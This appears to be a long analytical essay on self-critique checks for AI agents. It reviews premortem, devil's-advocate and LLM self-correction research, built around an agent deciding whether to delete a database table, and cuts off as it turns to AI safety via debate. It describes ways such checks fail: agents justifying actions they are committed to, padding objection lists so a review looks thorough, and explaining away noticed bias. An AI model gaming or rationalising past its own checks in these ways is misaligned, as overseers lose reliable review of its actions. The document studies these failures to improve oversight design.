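A language model can write ten objections as fluently as two, and it may have nothing like the feeling of getting stuck. If the backfire depends on that feeling, models may be immune to it. But a model chooses each word based on the text before it, including its own objections. An agent that has written a page of weak reasons to keep invoices_old could infer that no good reason exists. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments on people also partly support the opposite prediction. People who only read a list of arguments found a long list more persuasive than a short one. If a model treats its own list as a reader would, ten objections should make it less sure of the plan.

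Whether listing objections makes an agent more or less certain may depend on their quality. Ten plausible objections could make it less certain, while one plausible objection and nine trivial ones could make it more certain. The agent might also answer the objections as it writes them, for example by adding "but this is unlikely" to each. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that felt ease explains only a third to a half of the ease-of-retrieval effect. They mention that people who have to list many examples may also think of more that point the other way, which a model could do without feeling ease or difficulty.

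An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could take a set of plans, half of them known to be harmful, and ask a model for 0, 2 or 10 objections to each before it decides whether to act. Fresh copies of the model could read the same lists and make the same decisions. If the longer list made the model that wrote it more willing to carry out harmful plans but made the readers less willing, then writing the objections caused the backfire. If both became more willing, the more likely cause would be that the objections were weak.

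### How many objections to ask for

A designer might require ten objections so that the agent can't write one weak sentence and move on. But an agent with only three good objections will have to invent seven more. For invoices_old, it might add that deleting the table could slow the server, or that the table's name could confuse a new engineer. It can easily defeat these and then give the point about yearly use the same one-line reply. A log entry of "10 of 10 objections defeated" will look more impressive than "1 of 1", even though the check may have been less careful.

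If models resemble the people in these experiments, the quota could also make an agent that writes a long list more confident in its plan, and a separate judge that only reads the list more doubtful of it. An agent that judges its own plan would then let more harmful actions through, while a separate judge would stop more good ones.

Asking for very few objections has a drawback too. In the Gurkha experiment, listing two alternatives did not clearly reduce hindsight bias, although in the quiz experiment by Koriat and colleagues a single opposing reason did make people's confidence more realistic. An agent allowed to stop after two objections might stop before it thinks of the auditors. The critic should therefore search for as long as the stakes justify, but pass on only the objections that could change the decision, each with the fact that would settle it. If it finds none, it should be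 free to say so, provided it lists where it looked. For invoices_old, the report might read "no serious objection found; checked 90 days of logs, could not see the finance department's files". The judge would then know that somebody should ask finance before the agent deletes anything.

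## Premortems and devil's advocates in teams

People who see why a plan will fail often keep quiet, particularly when their manager likes the plan. Two techniques encourage them to speak. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A devil's advocate is a team member assigned to argue against the plan. Both techniques resemble the objection step of a self-rebuttal check. But team members may know different things, while an agent that criticises its own plan has only its own information.

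### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Over the next few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including things they would normally be too polite to mention.
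4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team goes on until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for people who plan air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already found a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

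The exercise also changes what makes a good impression. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's premortems as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. In an ordinary meeting, the same pressure might have kept her quiet. A language model has no job to protect, so this benefit may not apply to one.

In Klein's procedure, the project can go ahead even if nobody rebuts the reasons for failure on the list. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a premortem would usually lead a team to improve its plan slightly rather than abandon it. But Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants can exploit the exercise to weaken a plan or to delay it in a futile effort to remove every risk. This problem could be worse with a self-rebuttal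 check, because its objections can stop an action.

### More reasons and less confidence

Experiments on premortems have measured four outcomes: whether people become less confident in a plan, think of more reasons it could fail, make a better plan, and get better results. An effect on one outcome doesn't guarantee an effect on the next. An agent could become less sure about deleting the invoices_old table, list a dozen reasons to keep it, add a backup to the plan, and still delete the table without finding out that the backup doesn't work.

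The best-known claim about premortems is Klein's, that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in that study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study does not support the word "correctly". If an agent lists thirteen objections to deleting invoices_old instead of ten, the extra three help only if at least one of them is worth considering.

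Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested how premortems affect confidence. As Collins describes the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then wrote solutions to the problems, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

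The comparison with listing only cons is the most relevant to a self-rebuttal check, because simply asking for objections amounts to asking for cons. It suggests that a critic might have more effect if it were told that the company had deleted invoices_old and regretted it, and were asked what had happened. But the students could not find out whether the lockdown would have worked, and if it was a good plan, the group that lost the most confidence in it made the biggest mistake.

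The later rise in confidence may have occurred because the premortem group wrote better solutions, or because it had lost more confidence and so had more to regain. An agent that answers its own objections could likewise regain confidence before anyone has checked its answers.

A premortem can apparently lower confidence in a plan even when people do it alone. *Premortem*, a Michigan Technological University poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes an experiment in which 53 students saw an email giving everyone at a university five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task (reported *d* = 0.81). A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group. This is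 weak evidence that the two are equally effective, because an experiment of this size would detect a medium-sized difference only about a third of the time.

It is less clear that a premortem beats other ways of thinking about failure. Researchers at the same university compared it with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions they produced. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons, and groups thought of more solutions than individuals. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a critic might find more by trying both.

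Language models can also do premortems. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons students gave for a plan's failure with those a model such as GPT-4 gave for the same plan. Because this was a qualitative case study, it can show whether the reasons look similar but not how often either set would turn out to be right.

### Better plans and better results

Gallop and colleagues (2016) tested whether a premortem finds the right risks by giving 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a real project whose history the researchers knew. According to Collins, teams of four to six people learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. They then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo and to recommend changes. The torpedo had exploded only on contact, and the new fuse would set it off near its target.

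A panel of senior faculty scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness. The panel did not know which method each team had used. An item counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 on both scales. The premortem teams found more high-quality risks and made better changes. They also found more of the "black swans" (hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic risks) that people had missed in the historical case. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on this research, Gallop reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

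The black swan result is better evidence for a self-rebuttal check than a count of reasons is, because the researchers could compare the teams' warnings with what had happened. The yearly use of invoices_old is a small-scale example of this kind of risk. However, 101 people in teams of four to six make only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten per method. The scoring also rewarded creativity, which an objection doesn't need. The most important objection to a deletion may be a dull one, such as that nobody has tested the backup.

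Unlike Gallop's teams, the student cadets in *Premortem light* (2016) carried out their plans. Working in small teams, 48 members of Michigan Tech's military officer training programme completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a light premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, fixated less while solving problems and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. Later figures covering 52 cadets also show fewer fouls, with no change in the time spent planning or carrying out the plans.

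This is the most encouraging result for an agent, because the cadets performed better and did not just become more cautious. The study also compared the premortem with another way of evaluating plans, so the benefit did not come just from pausing to think. But an agent often cannot see the obstacles it faces, as cadets in a field exercise can.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique was much better at drawing out risks. This was a review of the site's own practice and not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how the projects would have gone without premortems.

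### Losing confidence without doing anything

People can become less confident in a plan and still do nothing to improve it. *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), reported three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. In the studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 predicted fantasy football results and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve.

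After making a prediction or setting a goal, some people imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Others explained a good outcome, or one the researchers did not describe as good or bad, and in some studies a control group explained nothing. Everyone could then try to improve their result, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction.

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to take action. The researchers call this a self-serving bias. That may be unfair to the people who predicted basketball results, since such predictions often do fail because of bad luck. It is a more serious criticism of people who set themselves a health goal, because they had more control over the outcome.

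These people worked alone, as an agent does when it criticises its own plan. An agent could write that a network fault might interrupt the deletion of invoices_old, which is true but gives it nothing to do. If it writes instead that it has not searched the company's scheduled jobs, it knows what to check next. This is another reason to attach to each objection the fact that would settle it. Klein's procedure also leads to action, because it ends with the manager looking for ways to improve the plan.

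The study deserves some caution because no journal seems to have published a full version, though Gandhi and colleagues also presented it in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings. Most of the tasks concerned sport or personal goals, and people might respond differently when deciding whether to delete a company's records. Still, the study had more than 2,000 participants, many more than the others, and it measured whether people acted.

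### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate raises objections on behalf of the whole team, and the other members may know that the advocate is playing a role. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether this matters. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read other people's arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In the groups with dissent, another person argued for a high amount, using the same arguments whether they were giving a sincere opinion or the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

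*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view, much as people can become more certain after resisting an attack on their opinion. The 2001 experiment compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. The sincere dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did. Apparently, people responded less well to an assigned critic even when they knew that the critic believed the argument.

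Charlan Nemeth, one of the researchers, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that someone who truly disagrees makes others think, whereas people cannot have a real argument with somebody who is pretending. She also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

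A language model told to write objections is closer to an assigned advocate than to a sincere dissenter. Its objections are weak evidence that it would have rejected the plan on its own. A designer could learn more by giving another model the facts about invoices_old and asking whether to delete the table, without telling it which side to take. If that model advises against the deletion when it was free to approve it, its answer is some evidence against deleting the table. But the judge should not dismiss a sound objection about the table's yearly use just because the critic was told to object.

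An assigned critic still seems to be better than none. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. This does not contradict Nemeth's result, because Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, not with having no advocate. Schwenk's finding also suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on team discussion, so a single agent may benefit from a separate critic's objections.

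In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers making strategic decisions in a laboratory. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less willing to accept those decisions. This matters in a company, which needs managers to support the decisions they carry out, but an agent can follow a revised plan without supporting it.

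### Knowledge that only one person has

Disagreement is particularly useful when each member of a team knows something that the others don't. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, and this selection made the best one look worse than the rest. The group could work out the right choice only by combining what its members knew.

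The researchers asked each student for a preference before forming the groups, so the disagreement was real. In a control condition, every member had all the information.

| Members of the group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
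| Had all the information from the start | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Across all the groups with incomplete information, those that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for those that agreed. One group that agreed discussed no facts. Its members told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate.

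The researchers had to sort students by preference, so they could not assign them to groups completely at random. This makes the 62% success rate harder to interpret, because the few students who preferred the best candidate based on the misleading information may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

A model that argues with itself has only one set of facts, and a fresh copy that reads the same logs has the same set. Several copies might disagree about what the facts mean, but none could add to them. In Klein's software team, by contrast, one member knew about the laptops and others knew about the faster method.

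In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested devil's advocates in teams whose members had different information. Teams with an advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The researchers caution that the benefit may be smaller when the crucial information is harder to uncover. An advocate who encourages members to share what they know still cannot supply a fact that none of them has.

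Unlike the students, an agent can look for more information, for instance from a second agent with access to the finance department's files. In the airline experiment, every group that had all the facts chose the right candidate, so an agent may gain more from finding more information than from arguing with itself for longer.

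## Experiments on language models criticising their own answers

When a language model checks its own answer, it may correct a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers have studied this mostly with exam-style questions, because they can count both kinds of change. In most of the experiments the model gets no new information, like an agent that rereads the 90-day log and reconsiders deleting invoices_old.

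The idea became popular in 2023, when Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a loop in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. They reported that this improved results. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse. Some of the gains in earlier work had depended on using the correct answers to guide revision. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when a model can get reliable outside feedback.

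### Corrected and spoiled answers

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on questions from three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short text), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer and told to check it. Checking lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

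Two rates determine the result. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

| Model and test | Right at first | Of these, spoiled | Wrong at first | Of these, corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
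| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 230 | 44 (19.1%) | 1,089 | 381 (35.0%) | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,049 | 44 (4.2%) | 270 | 130 (48.1%) | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 1,441 | 49 (3.4%) | 805 | 213 (26.5%) | +7.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,807 | 40 (1.4%) | 463 | 96 (20.7%) | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,921 | 159 (5.4%) | 349 | 122 (35.0%) | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most accuracy, even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers at first. Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its mistakes and was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still lost accuracy. It had answered 89% of the questions correctly at first, so it had far more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct.

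This may explain why another study found the opposite result for the same small model. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to correct its own answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 81.8% to 67.2%. In Zhang's experiment the model started at only 17.4%, presumably because the two studies asked for answers or scored them differently. With Zhang's harm and recovery rates, the formula gives a break-even point at an initial accuracy of about 65%, and a loss of about 9 points for a model that starts at 81.8%.

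The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ answers to revise under five instructions, some encouraging them to keep an answer and others to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while the more forceful instructions to switch spoiled more additional answers than they corrected. A designer who makes a critic harsher to catch more mistakes could get the same result.

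An instruction to be cautious about changing answers can leave mistakes uncorrected. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction, and the software also kept the answer whenever the model gave no clear verdict. The review made none of the model's 533 right answers wrong, but it also corrected none of its 786 wrong ones. If an agent reviewed its own actions this way, almost every action would be logged as passing without objection.

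Zhang also trained a separate program to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. Revising every BoolQ answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only those the program selected raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. These selection results are exploratory, because Zhang could not trace all of them to their original settings.

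### Tasks where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of task benefit from self-correction. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a larger Gemini model (3 Pro Preview on some tasks, 2.5 Pro on others).

The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Self-correction raised Mistral's score from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On average, it removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

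Results were less impressive on questions without such a simple test. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its answers were right at first, so it lost 38% of its right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, from 34.2% to 35.4%, even though it changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones.

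To test their explanation, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to verify an answer to each type of BBEH puzzle. Self-correction tended to help more on puzzles whose answers were rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on puzzles that needed more reasoning (0.54). The study did not compare self-correction with sampling several answers, so some of the gain may have come from a second attempt and not from the criticism.

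An agent's plan usually raises some questions that are easy to verify and some that are not. If the agent can open last night's backup, it can easily check whether the backup includes the table invoices_old. It can't easily check whether anybody will need the table in March, and reconsidering that question could just as easily replace a correct judgement with a wrong one as the reverse.

### Detecting, locating and fixing

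A model may be good at one step of self-correction and bad at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) studied three steps separately: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the mistake, and fixing it. Li tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and each model reviewed only the solutions it had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Fixed | Fixed after the model located the error |
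|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo identified most of its wrong solutions but could fix only about a quarter of them. Claude-3-Haiku labelled nearly all of its wrong solutions as correct, yet fixed a slightly larger share than GPT-3.5-Turbo did when asked to check and correct its work. It was probably solving the problems again without detecting a mistake. The detection rates are hard to interpret because the models never reviewed their correct solutions, so a model that labelled every solution as wrong would score 100%.

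Two of the models did worse when given hints about where the error was. The hints came from the models' own attempts to locate the errors, so they may often have pointed to the wrong step. An agent that objects to the wrong part of its plan could also spend its effort on a harmless step. For example, it might make the deletion of the table invoices_old slower and gentler without asking who uses the table.

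Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misunderstanding the problem, and that these are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. This would make self-rebuttal checks less useful for capable agents, because the mistakes left in their plans would be the ones they were least able to find. But the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the models classified their own errors.

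There is better evidence that models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors in a model's own output and in text from outside. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in outside text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. They were much more likely to write words that signal a correction when the error came from outside, and adding such a word to their own output helped them correct their own errors. The models therefore had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. As *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes, the figure comes from 14 open-source models without extended reasoning, so it may not apply to newer ones. The result is one argument for presenting a plan to a critic as somebody else's work.

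A model can also fail to notice what is missing. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems from 11 fields and used checklists to grade their answers. Most models gained little from five rounds of revision when they could not see the checklist. Reasoning models kept working on points they had already addressed. This habit would be a problem for the database agent, because the auditors do not appear in its plan.

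### Anchors on one side and on both

Several researchers have given language models exercises meant to reduce bias in people. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) used forecasting questions from an online game. One question was what the temperature would be at 1 PM during a beer festival in Ottawa. Every prompt included the previous Sunday's 1 PM temperature, 68°F. Some prompts also included a player's prediction of 60°F, and others a prediction of 76°F.

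The researchers tested four remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 12 questions of this type: reasoning step by step, stating general principles first, ignoring the prediction, and reflecting on the answer. None of them removed the anchoring. The two predictions for the Ottawa question were 16 degrees apart, and even after reflection, GPT-4's average answers differed by 15 degrees depending on which one it had seen.

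Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better, and its average answer was 68.5°F, very close to its answer without either. Lou and Sun tested this only on GPT-4. It helped on the 8 of 12 questions where one prediction was above the model's unanchored answer and the other below it. On the other four, the answer stayed far from the unanchored one.

That pattern suggests that the model may have been settling midway between the two predictions. On one of the four unsuccessful questions, its average answers were about 382,000 and 523,000 when it saw one prediction at a time, and about 454,000 when it saw both, which is almost exactly halfway. With neither, it answered 235,000. If an agent also settles between the claims it is given, adding an opposing claim helps only when the truth lies between them. An agent told both that "nobody uses this table" and that "everybody uses this table" might conclude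 that a few people do, without having learned anything about the company.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from giving models an extra turn to refine their answers. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect rose from 34.7% to 38.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B, though with about 100 questions, Llama's increase amounts to only a few answers. Asking the models to think carefully did not help either. Having them set a standard for their judgement before answering lowered the share to 24.7% for Llama but made no real difference to Qwen's total.

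Models that reason at length before answering were less susceptible to anchoring, even without the extra turn. Anchoring affected 22% of the questions for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Since these are different models from the ones that got the extra turn, the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the difference.

### Asking for doubts and asking for numbers

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) followed ChatGPT-4o's answers with the question "Could you be wrong?" One example concerned the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose. The model first explained the effect and the evidence for it, and mentioned that the effect is disputed only after the follow-up question. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero.

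In another example, the model answered a medical question about an invented disease as if it were real, but after the prompt it said the disease appeared to be fictional. Hills ran each of three examples more than ten times, with similar results. The prompt can evidently bring out relevant knowledge that the first answer left out. But all three examples began with a flawed answer, so they cannot show how often the same prompt would lead a model to cast doubt on a good one, which was the main cause of harm in Zhang's study.

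In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether asking models to express doubt through a range of estimates reduces bias in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6. The models solved probability problems that required combining a background rate with new evidence. They also estimated success rates from information that stated either how often something succeeded or how often it failed.

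| What the model had to give | Average error, combining evidence (points) | Average error, success or failure wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Asking for several weighted estimates doubled the error on the first kind of problem but reduced it on the second. The request for weights had led the models to produce worse estimates. The weighting itself had little effect, since the error changed by only about 0.05 points when Jhang gave every estimate in the same responses equal weight. Working through the arithmetic was best on both kinds of problem, which again favours a check with a definite method over a general request to reconsider.

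A separate part of the study used newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most effects were small or undetectable, and some went in opposite directions. A model that has been told an event happened should put its probability at 100%. Asking for several estimates moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer to 100% and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further away.

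The newer models also had less bias to remove. Random numbers had little influence on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. When those two and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to ignore a known outcome and estimate how likely it had been, they tended to give it a slightly lower probability than before they knew it, the reverse of human hindsight bias. A debiasing exercise designed for people may therefore target an error that a newer model doesn't make.

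### Looking for evidence against a guess

The most encouraging result for a human technique comes from an experiment that let models test their guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. A player who suspects that the rule is "even numbers" learns little from trying 8, 10, 12, but trying 3, 5, 7 could prove the guess wrong.

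Models also tended to propose triples that agreed with their current guess, and the models that did this less found the rule more often. The researchers then tried two instructions from studies of people. One, Think-in-Opposites, was to take one property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other, Dual-Goal, was to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement.

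Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These figures match the results of the six tests in which models used a thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before answering. In those tests, Think-in-Opposites raised the average to about 55% and Dual-Goal raised it to 57%. In the five tests without a thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, perhaps because a more complicated exercise overloads a weaker model.

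The instruction changed what the models looked for, but they also got new information from the feedback after every triple, so this was not self-critique alone. An agent could use the same approach on invoices_old. Checking last week's log again would be like proposing 8, 10, 12, because the agent already expects to find nothing there. Searching the scheduled jobs for anything that runs once a year could prove the agent wrong.

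### Noticing a bias and explaining it away

Models do not always act on the doubts they express. Feng and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with a prejudiced statement. In one example, a model had to compare a male and a female candidate for chief executive, and its reasoning began with the claim that such roles require dominance. The researchers then looked for words such as "Wait" or "But", which often signal that a model is reconsidering.

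Such words appeared in only 11.8% to 32.6% of cases. When they did appear, the models usually went on to justify the prejudice and reached a discriminatory conclusion. These words are a crude signal, since a model can write "but" without having noticed anything. Still, the result shows why a judge should not count an objection as serious scrutiny just because it appears in the text. The agent might write "Wait, the log covers only 90 days", add that old tables are rarely important, and delete the table anyway.

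Feng and colleagues also examined 1,000 questions without the forced opening, which might make the test seem artificial. Qwen3-8B got 89 of them wrong, and 29% of those wrong answers included reasoning that relied on a stereotype.

Asking four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to correct their own answers lowered their average scores across eight tests of fairness and reasoning by between 6.5 and 13.5 points. The researchers then trained a model on about 20,000 examples that included biased answers and their corrections. After this training, self-correction raised scores, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Most of the improvement was already in the model's first answers.

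More specific instructions may also help. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five methods that reduce stereotyping in people into procedures for models. Across three models and five tests of bias, guided revision, either alone or combined with training, ranked above the eleven other debiasing methods tested. Feng and colleagues used different models and tests, so the guidance may not explain why the results differed. Still, the study suggests that revision does not always make bias worse.

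A model's ability to describe its faults is weak evidence of good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the age and sex of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, while three models did no better than chance. After learning the correct answers, the least accurate and most confident model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. The study used only three texts, and the explanations came too late to change any answers.

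### From revising an answer to stopping an action

Most of these studies measure whether a revised answer is better than the original. A self-rebuttal check has an easier task in one respect, because it can prevent a bad action without finding a good alternative. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed only 27% of its wrong solutions but recognised 82% of them. If the solutions had been plans, a check could have stopped the ones the model recognised as wrong and asked a person. Claude-3-Haiku fixed slightly more, but it would have let nine out of ten wrong solutions through such a check. The recovery rate, which is the share of wrong solutions a model fixes, can therefore be a misleading measure of how well the model would do in a check.

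The two kinds of error also have different consequences. On an exam, one spoiled answer cancels out one corrected answer. Suppose instead that an agent plans 1,000 deletions, 20 of them harmful, and that a check stops 35% of the harmful ones and 5.4% of the others. These are Llama-3.1-70B's recovery and harm rates on BoolQ, used only as an illustration. The check would stop 7 harmful deletions and 53 good ones, which would be a net loss of 46 if they were exam answers. The check could still be worthwhile if each false alarm took an engineer a minute to resolve and each missed harmful deletion caused the company weeks of work.

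Stopping an action can also do harm, though. If the server is about to run out of disk space, blocking a safe deletion could cause the outage that the engineer was trying to prevent. Zhang's formula can weight answers that revision spoils differently from those it corrects, and it includes the computation that revision requires, but the experiments weight both equally and ignore computation. The results therefore don't show whether the same model would be a worthwhile check on actions.

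An agent may also find it harder to criticise an action than an answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it, although the experiment did not isolate that cause. The agents' confidence still helped to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. But if an agent says it is 95% sure that nobody needs invoices_old, that should not count as meeting a 90% threshold until somebody has checked such statements against outcomes.

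## Debate and critics separate from the agent

If an agent tends to defend a plan it has already made, a separate critic could write the objections. Researchers have studied this mainly through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The judge is usually a person or a weaker model, because debate is meant to let people supervise models with more knowledge than they have.

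### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The method in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) relies on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, two models advise someone on where to go on holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to settle only this last point, rather than compare everything about the two places.

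In the theory, the judge is a quick procedure H that returns yes or no. In a debate with two steps, one model answers a question q with a proposal x, and the other attacks it with an objection y. The first model can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

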